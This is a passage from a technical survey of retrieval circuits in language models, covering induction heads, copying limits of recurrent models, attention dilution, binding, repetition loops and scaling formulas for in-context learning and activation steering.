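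The trick fails with two layers because, after the first layer, the stream at f₃ contains a record of the question mark before it, so Alice's sums depend on Bob's tokens. The smeared keys that Olsson and colleagues gave their one-layer models avoid the bound in the same way, because each key mixes two neighbouring tokens. Adding a feed-forward layer does not avoid the bound, since the theorem already allows any calculation at a single position before and after attention.

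*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) notes that similar arguments show that small one-layer models cannot check nested brackets. It also gives the two-layer induction construction as a worked example.

The bound is weak at ordinary scales. A one-layer model with 12 heads, an embedding dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers has a size of 147,456, so the theorem does not rule out success on contexts of a few thousand tokens. Yet the one-layer models that Olsson and colleagues trained showed very little in-context learning even on contexts of 512 tokens, probably because training does not find the brute-force solutions that a large one-layer model could hold.

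### Chains of lookups

Some questions need several lookups in a row. If one sentence names Boris as Anna's manager and another names Chen as Boris's manager, finding the manager of Anna's manager takes two lookups. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) studied an abstract version of this task, called k-hop induction, in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*. The model finds the most recent earlier copy of the current token, moves to the token after it, and repeats the search from there, going further back each time.

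This sequence of 17 tokens needs eight hops:

h i g h f g e f d e c d b c a b a

The final a leads to b at position 16. The previous b leads to c at position 14, and so on through d, e, f, g and h to i at position 2. A model that made one hop per layer, after a first layer of previous-token heads, would need nine layers. Sanford and colleagues' construction needs five, because every position does its own search at the same time:

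| After layer | Hops covered | Position found from the final a | Token there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 16 | b |
| 3 | 2 | 14 | c |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | e |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | i |

In layer 3, the final position reads from position 16, which already holds the location of position 14. In layer 4, it reads from position 14, which by then holds the location two hops from itself. Each layer doubles the number of hops, so k hops take ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. When k is not a power of two, the model keeps a second pointer and moves it only at the layers that correspond to the 1s in k's binary form.

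The researchers showed that a much shallower design cannot work for narrow models when the number of hops grows as a power of the context length, but their proof assumes a well-known, unproven conjecture about parallel computing. Under this conjecture, many machines that each hold a small part of a graph with n nodes need about log n rounds of messages to tell one large ring from two half-sized ones. The result describes how depth must grow with the number of hops, but does not prove that eight hops need exactly five layers.

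Trained models nevertheless followed the formula closely. On sequences of 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet, four-layer models did well up to four hops, five-layer models up to eight, and six-layer models up to 16. Their attention patterns also resembled the pointers in the construction.

Recurrent models read one token at a time and cannot double in this way. Sanford and colleagues proved that these models need either k layers or a width proportional to at least n/k⁶. Similarly, a one-layer transformer that writes out intermediate steps must either write at least k tokens or have a size proportional to at least n/k⁶. With eight hops, k⁶ is 262,144, so these two bounds rule out little until contexts reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

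### Copying from a fixed-size memory

A transformer stores the keys and values of every token it has read. Recurrent models, including LSTMs and newer state-space models such as Mamba, instead keep a fixed-size state that they update at each token. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a counting argument to show that no model with a fixed-size state can copy arbitrarily long strings.

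With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are Vⁿ strings of length n. Once the model has read the string, everything it writes depends on its state. If the state has b bits, it can take at most 2ᵇ values, so the model can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies:

$$\text{share of strings copied correctly}\le\frac{2^{b}}{V^{n}}\qquad\text{so copying all of them needs}\quad b\ge n\log_2 V$$

Storing a random token from a vocabulary of 50,257 takes about 15.6 bits, so a string of 1,000 takes about 15,600. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each has 32,000 bits, so it could hold about 2,000 random tokens. For strings of 2,100 tokens, it would be almost 800 bits short. Each missing bit halves the share of strings the state can copy, so it could copy almost none of them.

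Ordinary text needs less room because it is partly predictable. At an average loss of 3 nats, a token carries about 4.3 bits, so an ideal compressor could fit more than 7,000 tokens into the same state. Similarly, Jelassi and colleagues found that shuffling the words of a passage made it harder for both pretrained transformers and pretrained Mamba models to copy, and the effect was larger for Mamba.

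Attention avoids the limit because its memory grows with the text. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies a string by finding where the last g tokens appeared in it and copying what followed. It makes a mistake only if some run of g tokens occurs twice. In a random string of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V, the probability of this is below n²/Vᵍ. For 300 random letters and g = 5, it is less than 0.8%. Longer strings need longer matches, so the model's width has to grow, but only with the logarithm of the length.

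The transformers they trained seem to copy in a similar way. Planting duplicate runs of up to four tokens in a string hardly changed accuracy, but duplicates of five or more tokens lowered it, which suggests that the model was matching about five tokens at a time.

### How attention spreads over a long context

Keeping every token in memory does not guarantee that a head can single out the right one. Suppose the match scores g more than each of the other positions, which all tie. Among n positions, softmax gives the match a weight of:

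$$w=\frac{e^{g}}{e^{g}+n-1}$$

With a gap of 5, the match receives as much attention as 148 other positions combined. It therefore gets most of the attention when there are 99 other positions but not when there are 9,999, an effect called attention dilution.

| Positions | Weight on the match with a gap of 5 | Gap needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 9.1 |
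| 10,000 | 0.015 | 11.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00015 | 16.0 |

Suppose a head would raise the right token's logit by 13 if it read only from the match. If the match's attention score were 5 higher than every other token's, the head would raise that logit by 7.8 at 100 positions and by about 0.2 at 10,000. In the longer context, most of the head's output would come from unrelated tokens, and a word that made up 5% of the context would receive more than three times as much total attention as the match.

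Dilution occurs when the score gap is fixed, but a model can learn a larger gap. To keep the weight on the right position constant, the gap has to grow with the logarithm of the context length, so going from 100 positions to 10,000 requires an extra 4.6. The two-layer construction for the induction task can produce this growth because its precision also increases with log n. Matching more tokens helps too, since each one adds to the score. D'Angelo and colleagues' formula for the best match weight also gives larger values for longer sequences. However, training only on short contexts puts less pressure on a model to learn so large a gap. In real text, a longer context also contains more near matches, whose scores may be close to that of the right position.

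### Retrieval in trained models

On ordinary text, retrieval accounts for most of the difference in performance between attention and some alternatives that need less compute. In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) pretrained 17 models, some with attention and others with gated convolutions, which combine tokens at different distances using weights fixed in training. Tokens that completed a word pair already present in the text but rare in the training data made up only 6.4% of all tokens but 82% of the gap in perplexity (the exponential of the average loss). On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, compared with 3.43 for a gated-convolution model 20 times its size.

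Earlier synthetic tests had missed this weakness because they used only one lookup per sequence, at a fixed position and with a small vocabulary. Real text requires many lookups over varying distances. Arora and colleagues proved that gated convolutions need a width that grows with sequence length to handle such lookups, while attention does not. Adding input-dependent sparse attention closed 97.4% of the gap.

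Models can fail to retrieve information even when their memory is large enough to hold it. In Jelassi and colleagues' 2024 tests, a transformer with 410 million parameters beat Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion at finding a number in a phone book of 70 or more entries. Even the smallest transformer copied passages of text far better than the Mamba models, although the larger Mamba models had enough bits in their states to hold the passages.

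Putting the question first makes the memory limit largely irrelevant, because the model can look for the match and ignore the rest. With this ordering, recurrent models in the 2024 study handled strings much longer than those they were trained on. But *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) reports that Mamba can still fail to pick out the right information when the question comes first, and concludes that Mamba's retrieval mechanism needs improvement. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) traces one apparent limit of the architecture entirely to the training data, and conjectures that all such failures within a model's capacity come from gaps in training. That is a strong claim to base on one case, and the counting argument still applies beyond that capacity.

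Many recent models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with attention. *Retrievit* (Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues, March 2026) compared hybrids with transformers and purely recurrent Mamba models at about 150 million parameters. The models had to find a pair of tokens in a sequence and reproduce the three that followed. Hybrids learned this from the least data, about a tenth of what the Mamba models needed. Transformers did best when the task was instead to give a token's position.

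Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, tested what attention and recurrence each contribute in two trained hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. After the models read a context, the researchers erased either the stored keys and values or the recurrent state, then asked a question. With only the keys and values, the models kept 64–98% of their accuracy at looking up items in a small dictionary or list. With only the recurrent state, accuracy fell to zero. The pattern reversed when the models had to follow an instruction to answer in a certain language. They kept 70–80% of their accuracy with only the recurrent state and about 1% with only the keys and values.

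Erasing half of a model's memory creates a condition that never occurs in normal use, so the researchers also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent state from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer contained the fact from the first context and was in the language requested by the second. Training seems to have left exact lookup to the attention layers in these hybrids, even though a recurrent state can support some retrieval. Recurrent models without attention manage some recall, and the hybrids restricted to their recurrent state failed even on very short lists, which would easily fit in it.

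A hybrid avoids the memory limit only if some of its attention reaches the whole context. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) proves that a hybrid whose attention covers only a fixed window of recent tokens still has a limit on recall. It can look up anything inside the window, but older information must pass through the fixed-size state.

Full attention also works less well on long inputs, partly because of how models represent position. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers to copy strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. Accuracy fell quickly with rotary encodings, a common method that rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. It stayed almost perfect when some heads saw only the last few tokens and others ignored position. Pantazopoulos and colleagues also found that transformers with rotary encodings did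 poorly on sequences longer than those in training, while hybrids stayed accurate until sequences were about ten times as long. Both studies stopped at 1,000 tokens. A head that gives the matching token a weight of 0.9 at that length would give it less than 0.01 at a million tokens if the gap between its score and the other tokens' scores stayed the same.

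## Behaviours traced to retrieval circuits

A circuit that finds an earlier match and copies what followed should affect what models do outside the tests used to find it. Researchers have looked for its effects in how models get stuck repeating themselves, order the items they recall from a list, match people to their properties, and form internal "maps" as they process text.

### Repetition loops

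Language models sometimes write the same sentence over and over. If induction heads are responsible, such a loop should strengthen itself, because every copy adds another earlier match with the same continuation. Suppose that everything else the model takes into account weighs as much as one match and gives the repeated token a probability of 0.1. After n copies, the probability of each further token in the sentence is (n + 0.1)/(n + 1):

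| Copies so far | Probability of the next token | Probability of repeating all ten tokens of a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.58 |

A model that samples from these probabilities will usually leave the loop early. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most probable token, it never leaves, because the repeated token is already the most probable after the first copy. When a Bayesian predictor samples its own text, tokens that break the repetition lower its confidence in the loop and, on average, offset the tokens that raise it, as in the martingale test, but greedy decoding never picks the tokens that break the repetition.

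Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4b the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 sentences. With greedy decoding, the model fell into a loop in 82% of cases. They compared these natural loops with prompted ones, in which the prompt already contained the looping words twice, so the model wrote the same text in both conditions. In both, the probability of continuing the loop rose with each cycle, as the induction account predicts. But in natural loops it was already high in the earliest cycles, when there was little to copy, so copying may sustain a loop that something else started.

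Some heads also behaved differently in the two conditions. Two heads favoured the loop in both, and in natural loops they peaked only at the second cycle, when the text contained enough repetition to copy. A third head favoured the loop in natural text but counted against it in prompted loops, and a fourth was strongly active only in prompted loops. A study using only prompted loops would have identified the fourth head as a cause of repetition and missed the third, so researchers need to retest heads found on artificial prompts on natural text. Mahaut and Franzon measured only what each head's output favoured, so ablation is still needed to test whether their candidate heads cause repetition.

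An obvious test is to weaken the induction heads and see whether the loops stop. In *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argued that these heads dominate the other heads during a loop, and proposed scaling them down. They argued only informally that this dominance grows at each step, and the preprint has carried a withdrawal notice since December 2025.

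In an independent experiment on GPT-2 small, removing the six strongest induction heads made the model repeat nearby tokens more often, the opposite of what the simple account predicts. Removing other heads made almost no difference. After "The capital of India is", for example, removing the induction heads changed the top prediction from "home" to "India". The effect was largest with three to five heads removed, and it also appeared, more weakly, in GPT-2 medium. Induction heads could still sustain long loops, since looping through a sentence is different from repeating a nearby word, but weakening them clearly doesn't reduce every kind of repetition.

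Removing induction heads can also impair in-context learning. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, had Llama-3.1-8B label letter sequences as patterned or random from ten examples. Removing one induction head had little effect, but removing three or more cut the share of patterned sequences the model recognised by about 75 percentage points. Its performance on random sequences initially improved, so part of the change was a shift towards answering "random". When more heads were removed, some of its outputs were broken.

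Doan and colleagues had more success with repetition neurons, feed-forward units that become more active once a loop begins. They report that switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition with only a small loss on the labelling tasks. These neurons may not simply act on what induction heads detect. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found them concentrated at similar depths to induction heads in Gemma-2B, but found no strong alignment in Pythia-2.8B or LLaMA-3.2-3B.

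Training data also affect how much a model repeats itself. When Li and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 models on text sorted by how repetitive it was, more repetitive text produced more repetitive models. But models trained on the same data can still differ. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) started models from 96 random pairs of tokens and repeatedly took the most probable next token, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. Pythia-160m ended up repeating a single token in 43% of runs, compared with 5% for GPT-Neo-125m, a transformer of similar size trained on the same collection of text. Larger GPT-Neo models often produced a line break, as Pythia did, but rarely kept repeating it.

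An induction head cannot explain how a run reaches the line break, because two different tokens contain no earlier match. It could help the run stay there, since the context then contains two line breaks in a row, but Vera Zúñiga did not test this. The result also covers only very short contexts. In a related experiment, nine tokens of preceding text were enough to change it.

### Recall order

People who have just recalled one item from a list tend to recall a neighbour next, most often the following item but sometimes the preceding one. The induction account predicts that an induction head will favour only the following item, because its circuit has no mechanism for retrieving the preceding one.

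In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle of the list. They measured the probability of each of the other words coming next, averaging over 5,000 shuffles to cancel out associations between particular words. Qwen, Gemma and the instruction-tuned version of Mistral favoured the word that had followed the repeated one in the list, with no matching rise for the word before it.

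The researchers then removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and, as a control, random heads from outside the top 300. The table shows the probability the instruction-tuned models assign to the following word. Removing one random head changes little, so the values in the first column are close to those of the intact model.

| Model | One random head removed | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
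|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54% | 0.02% | 0.59% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.50% | 0.16% | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.17% |

Removing random heads often strengthened the preference, perhaps because some of them normally suppress copying. But in base Gemma, which had the strongest preference (7.1%), removing 100 random heads reduced it to 0.5%, almost as low as removing induction heads did (0.2%). The difference was clearer when only 30 heads were removed, with the preference falling to 2.2% for random heads and 0.2% for induction heads.

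Two earlier papers provide similar evidence. In small models, *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) removed the roughly 5% of heads with the highest induction scores, and the preference disappeared. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had much less effect, which is a stricter control than choosing heads from any layer. *Beyond Semantics* (2025) found that removing induction heads lowered the probability of the following word more than removing random heads did in 13 of 16 comparisons, but the median difference was only 0.0035 percentage points.

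Bajaj and colleagues also tested recall directly. Their prompts showed lists of 14 letters, each followed by an exact copy, and ended with a list for the model to copy. The table gives the probability that instruction-tuned models followed one recalled letter with the next:

| Heads removed | Llama, induction | Llama, random | Qwen, induction | Qwen, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
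| 50 | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The comparison at 50 heads is good evidence that induction heads matter for ordered recall. At 100 heads, both kinds of ablation ruin performance on the task, so that comparison is uninformative. The gap at 50 heads was also smaller in the base version of Llama (0.64 against 0.80).

These results are not very surprising, because the researchers chose heads that attend to the token after an earlier match and then tested whether models predict that token. Llama, however, copied lists almost perfectly when the prompt included examples of copying, but a single repeated word barely made it favour the word that had followed it earlier. This may be because one repetition after 500 words without any is weak evidence that the list is starting again, while several complete copies are strong evidence. The induction circuit explains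 how the model finds the next word, but not what determines whether the model predicts it.

Removing induction heads also made Llama and base Mistral more likely to repeat the current word. A similar shift could explain why GPT-2 became more repetitive without its induction heads.

### Which property belongs to whom

After "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves", an induction head could match "loves" to its earlier occurrences and predict "jam" or "pie". But after the full question, "Who loves pie?", a simple match on "pie" would return the full stop that followed it. To answer correctly, the model has to link "Ann" with "pie", which researchers call binding.

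In 2023, Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that models mark an entity and its property with corresponding binding vectors, which let the model use one to find the other. They studied lists of only two or three groups. Several later studies described retrieval by position. To find the name grouped with "pie", for example, the model locates "pie" in the second group and then takes the name from that group.

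Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested this account on longer lists. They distinguished three kinds of information that a model could use by patching between prompts such as these:

- **Original:** "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- **Source of the patch:** "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

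They took the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt, just before the model retrieves its answer, and inserted it into the first. The model's new answer depends on what the stream carries:

| Information in the patch | New answer |
|---|---|
| Position: use the second group | jam |
| Word: find what goes with "Ann" | ale |
| Direct pointer: find "pie" | pie |

With 20 groups, position almost alone determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining errors fell on groups close to the one position indicated, so the positional signal seemed to be approximate.

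The other two kinds of information were more precise. The model relied mainly on the word when the answer came last in its group, and on the direct pointer when it came first. This is because attention carries information only from earlier positions to later ones. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "tea" can receive information about "Tim", but not the reverse. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore has to use "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim" and then follow it.

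A pointer to "pie" and the answer "pie" would produce the same result in this test, so the researchers also patched from a prompt whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". This is what we would expect if the patch contained a pointer with nothing to point to. When they patched one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

They then combined the three kinds of information in a formula for the logit of the answer in group i:

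$$Y_i=w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i\mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,[i=i_L]+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,[i=i_R]$$

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups indicated by position, word and pointer. The first term is a bell curve whose width σ depends on the position, while the other two each add support to a single group. If σ is 2, a group next to the correct one gets 88% as much support from position. A strong word match or pointer can determine the choice, but without either, the model may easily pick a neighbouring group.

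The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2b's average predictions after patching and tested it on held-out combinations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's was 0.95, compared with 0.44 for position alone and 0.50 for a uniform guess. This is strong evidence that position alone does not explain the model's predictions. The broader pattern also appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. But a formula for average predictions may hide differences between individual prompts, and patching the whole residual stream does not show which heads supplied each kind of information.

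Adding irrelevant sentences between the groups weakened the influence of the word and made position less precise. With 10,000 tokens of padding, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why models often miss information in the middle of a long text. Limits on attention over long contexts could also contribute, but their experiment does not isolate that cause.

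### A grid in the model's representations

In work first released in 2024, Park and colleagues arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", in a four-by-four grid. They gave a model a random walk through the grid, in which each word was a horizontal or vertical neighbour of the one before. As the walk grew longer, the model put more of its probability on valid next words, and its internal vectors changed too. When the researchers averaged the vectors for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions, the plot resembled the grid, with neighbouring words close together.

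Park and colleagues concluded that the model had reorganised its representations to reflect the grid, and that this allowed it to predict valid steps. But induction heads could do the task without representing the grid. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, the two must be neighbours, so copying a word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word always gives a valid step. The grid has 24 links, so a walk of 1,400 words crosses each one about 29 times in each direction, which is enough for a circuit that counts continuations.

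Other researchers repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and removed up to 32 of its 1,024 heads at a time:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the plot |
|---|---|---|
| 32 strongest induction heads | Much lower, but still rises with context | Remains |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | Much lower, and stops rising | Breaks up |
| 32 random heads | Slightly lower | Not reported |

The first row is the most informative because it shows that the model could have the grid in its representations and still predict badly, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. The second row cannot show whether the grid helps, because removing previous-token heads also removes the records that induction heads use.

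Previous-token heads could produce the grid as a by-product, because the preceding word they record is always a neighbour in this walk. Averaged over many visits, the vector for "apple" therefore contains some of each neighbour's vector. Suppose that the words start with unrelated vectors of equal length, and that each word with four neighbours adds the average of their vectors to its own. The cosine similarity between two such words on a large grid is then:

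| Relation on the grid | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Next to each other | 0.40 |
| Diagonal | 0.10 |
| Two steps apart in a straight line | 0.05 |
| Further apart | 0 |

This mixing makes the vectors of words that are close on the grid similar, even though no component computes the grid's shape. In a simulation with 16 random vectors, one round of mixing was enough for the grid to appear in the plot. The model's individual vectors also fit this explanation. For example, when "math" followed "plane", the vector for "math" tended to lie between the two words' average vectors.

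The simulation simply adds one word's vector to another's, whereas real heads transform the information they copy, and later layers change it further. Mixing also does not explain why the grid becomes clear only late in the walk, since previous-token heads are active from the start. Accuracy kept rising even after the researchers removed the strongest induction heads, which could be due to weaker induction heads or another mechanism.

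The plot by itself is therefore poor evidence that the model uses a map, because a simple retrieval circuit would explain both the accuracy and much of the geometry. A better test would leave out one link, so that the walk never crosses it in either direction. A model that only recalls observed pairs would have no basis for predicting that step, whereas a model that had inferred the grid could work out the missing link from the surrounding words. Lepori and colleagues reported in 2026 that models encoded the layout in such tasks but struggled to use it for other spatial reasoning, which also suggests that they make little use of the map.

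## Predicting how behaviour shifts as examples accumulate

A developer who tests a model with five examples in its prompt may want to know what it will do after a hundred. Olsson and colleagues warned that this is hard to anticipate. Long conversations can also change a model's answers considerably. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs shifted by 54.7% after ten rounds of discussion about moral dilemmas and safety.

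*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for how a model's behaviour shifts as examples accumulate in its context.

### Prior, steering and evidence

The formula uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of a behaviour divided by the probability of its absence. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and log-odds of −6 to about 0.25%. For a prompt with N examples that all show the behaviour:

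$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,m+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The prior, b, is the log-odds without any examples. The term am is the effect of steering with strength m, and the last term is the evidence from the examples.

Earlier measurements found that a model's loss falls as a power law as examples accumulate. Bigelow and colleagues therefore give later examples less weight, using the same form that Wurgaft and colleagues used for training steps. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the first example adds 1 to the log-odds and the hundredth adds 0.05. This discount is an assumption chosen to match the measurements, and Bayes' rule alone does not imply it. If the examples were independent, Bayes' rule would weight them equally and the log-odds would rise in a straight line.

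Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. To build the vector, the researchers average the stream over prompts that end with the answer matching the behaviour, then subtract the average over prompts that end with the other answer. They multiply the difference by a number m and add it to the stream at one layer.

Suppose the log-odds of the behaviour depend linearly on the residual stream's component along a direction d. Steering by adding m·d to the stream then raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to m, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues interpret this as a change in the model's prior. But the formula only adds the terms together, so a good fit cannot show whether steering changes the prior or acts like a fixed amount of extra evidence.

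### Why a gradual build-up looks sudden

Take a behaviour with b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that its log-odds are −6 + √N. The last two columns add steering that raises the log-odds by 2:

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability | Log-odds with steering | Probability with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
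| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

The behaviour reaches 50% at 36 examples, or at 16 with steering. In general, the crossover is at:

$$N^*=\left(-\frac{b+a\,m}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

The first 16 examples add 4 to the log-odds but raise the probability to only 12%. The next 48 add another 4 and raise it to 88%. The change looks sudden, even though each example adds less evidence than the one before, because a unit of log-odds changes the probability far more near 50% than near 0 or 100%.

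The change looks even sharper if the model always gives its more probable answer. That answer switches at 36 examples, even though each example near that point changes the probability by only about two percentage points. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages sway yes-or-no judgements, found that the underlying probabilities shifted continuously when answers flipped in this way.

Steering can also seem harmless when tested without examples. In the table, the same vector adds less than two percentage points with an empty prompt but 38 points with a prompt containing 36 examples.

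### What the experiments tested

Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, with five personas that its training discourages, such as narcissism and moral nihilism. Each persona had 1,000 questions asking whether a statement was something the model would say. The answer that matched the persona was "yes" for half the questions and "no" for the rest, so the model could not succeed by copying the most common answer in the prompt. The prompts contained between 0 and 128 examples, and the researchers averaged the model's probabilities over 100 random sequences for each setting. In a separate task, the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news.

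They fitted the four parameters separately for each behaviour and model, using 29 steering strengths and 25 numbers of examples. To test the formula, they left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results for those strengths:

| Test | Correlation with the model's probabilities |
|---|---|
| Five personas, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 |
| Five personas, Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.98 |
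| Five personas, Gemma-2-9B | 0.97 |
| Swapped sentiment labels, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 |
| Traits the model already tends to show, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |

This is good evidence that the effects of steering and examples add up on the log-odds scale, at least for average behaviour. It does not answer the developer's question, because every fit included results for all numbers of examples up to 128. The researchers predicted the effect of steering strengths left out of the fit, but did not use results from a few examples to predict the effect of many.

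A forecast can also correlate highly with the true curve and still get the crossover badly wrong. Suppose the true log-odds are −6 + N^0.5 and the forecast is −6 + N^0.45. The forecast crossover is at 54 examples instead of 36, yet the two probability curves have a correlation of about 0.98 across the 25 example counts in the experiment.

Bigelow and colleagues also compared the predicted and observed crossovers directly. The correlation was 0.97 in Llama and Gemma and 0.91 in Qwen. This is a better check, although a correlation would not reveal forecasts that were all too high by the same proportion.

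### Earlier scaling laws

Researchers had already fitted curves to in-context learning. Kaplan and colleagues described how loss falls with position in the text, and in 2024 Anil and colleagues fitted power laws to the number of examples. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a curve from Bayesian averaging over tasks. With two tasks, the probability of the next example after n examples is:

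$$p_n=\frac{\rho_1P_1^{Kn+1}+\rho_2P_2^{Kn+1}}{\rho_1P_1^{Kn}+\rho_2P_2^{Kn}}$$

Here ρ is a task's prior, P is the probability of each example under that task, and K measures how much the model learns from one example. In this law, evidence grows linearly with the number of examples. If extra training lowered a behaviour's prior log-odds from −3 to −6, the model would need twice as many examples to reach the crossover between tasks. Under Bigelow and colleagues' formula with α = 0.5, it would need four times as many (36 instead of 9).

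Arora and colleagues compared their law with three others on GINC, the synthetic dataset from Xie and colleagues' work, and on seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table gives the typical error as a fraction of the average probability:

| Law | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, fitted to the first 5% and tested on the rest | Seven language models, fitted to the whole curve |
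|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Logistic in log n | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |

The test in the middle column is the closest to the developer's question. The Bayesian law did best there, and the bounded power law did worst, although it had fitted the whole curve as well as any other law. A good fit to a finished curve is therefore a poor guide to how well a law extrapolates. That test covered only small models trained on synthetic data. On the language models, most of the differences were not statistically significant, and Arora and colleagues do not claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

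They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the fitted prior for undesirable behaviours, but enough examples still brought those behaviours back. In the worked example above, lowering b by 2 would move the crossover from 36 examples to 64. A test with only a few examples could therefore make the tuning look more effective than it is.

### Where simple addition fails

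The formula fails when steering is too strong. In Llama-3.1-8B, it held for strengths up to 3 in either direction for some personas and up to 1.5 for others. Beyond that, the probabilities drifted towards 50%, even with many examples in the prompt. One possible explanation, from *Why Steering Works* (2026), is that strong steering pushes the model's internal state outside the region where it can produce coherent text. In phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect at any strength.

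The formula also describes averages better than individual prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that a steering vector can work on some inputs but have a weaker effect, no effect or the opposite effect on others. The average shift could therefore be steady while the effect on a particular prompt is unpredictable.

The prior may not carry over in full either. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly models favoured different answers to a problem, then proposed one answer and measured again. A Bayesian model would add the new evidence to its earlier log-odds. On arithmetic problems, the models kept only 20–65% of those earlier log-odds. If a model kept 40%, prior log-odds of −6 would count as −2.4, so evidence worth +4 would bring the total to +1.6 instead of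 −2.

A proposed answer is a different kind of evidence from a series of examples, so this result does not refute Bigelow and colleagues' formula. But it means a developer cannot safely assume that a prior measured on an empty prompt keeps its full weight. Kawada and Kellis also found that the order of the evidence mattered, whereas the formula depends only on the number of examples.

More examples don't always have more effect. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that performance on its tasks dropped sharply beyond about 900 examples, whereas under the formula the probability keeps rising towards 100%. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each model's context window because many models performed worse there. Forecasts based on 128 examples may therefore fail in much longer prompts.

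### The same curve from different circuits

A formula that predicts behaviour does not identify the heads that produce it. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of curve to Llama-3.1-8B on random walks like those of Park and colleagues, one through a grid of 16 words and the other through a ring. The grid has 24 links and the ring has 16, so the grid takes more information to describe, and its fitted prior was lower. They argue that a circuit that only copies would treat the two graphs alike, so the lower prior suggests that the model infers the graphs' structure and favours simpler structures.

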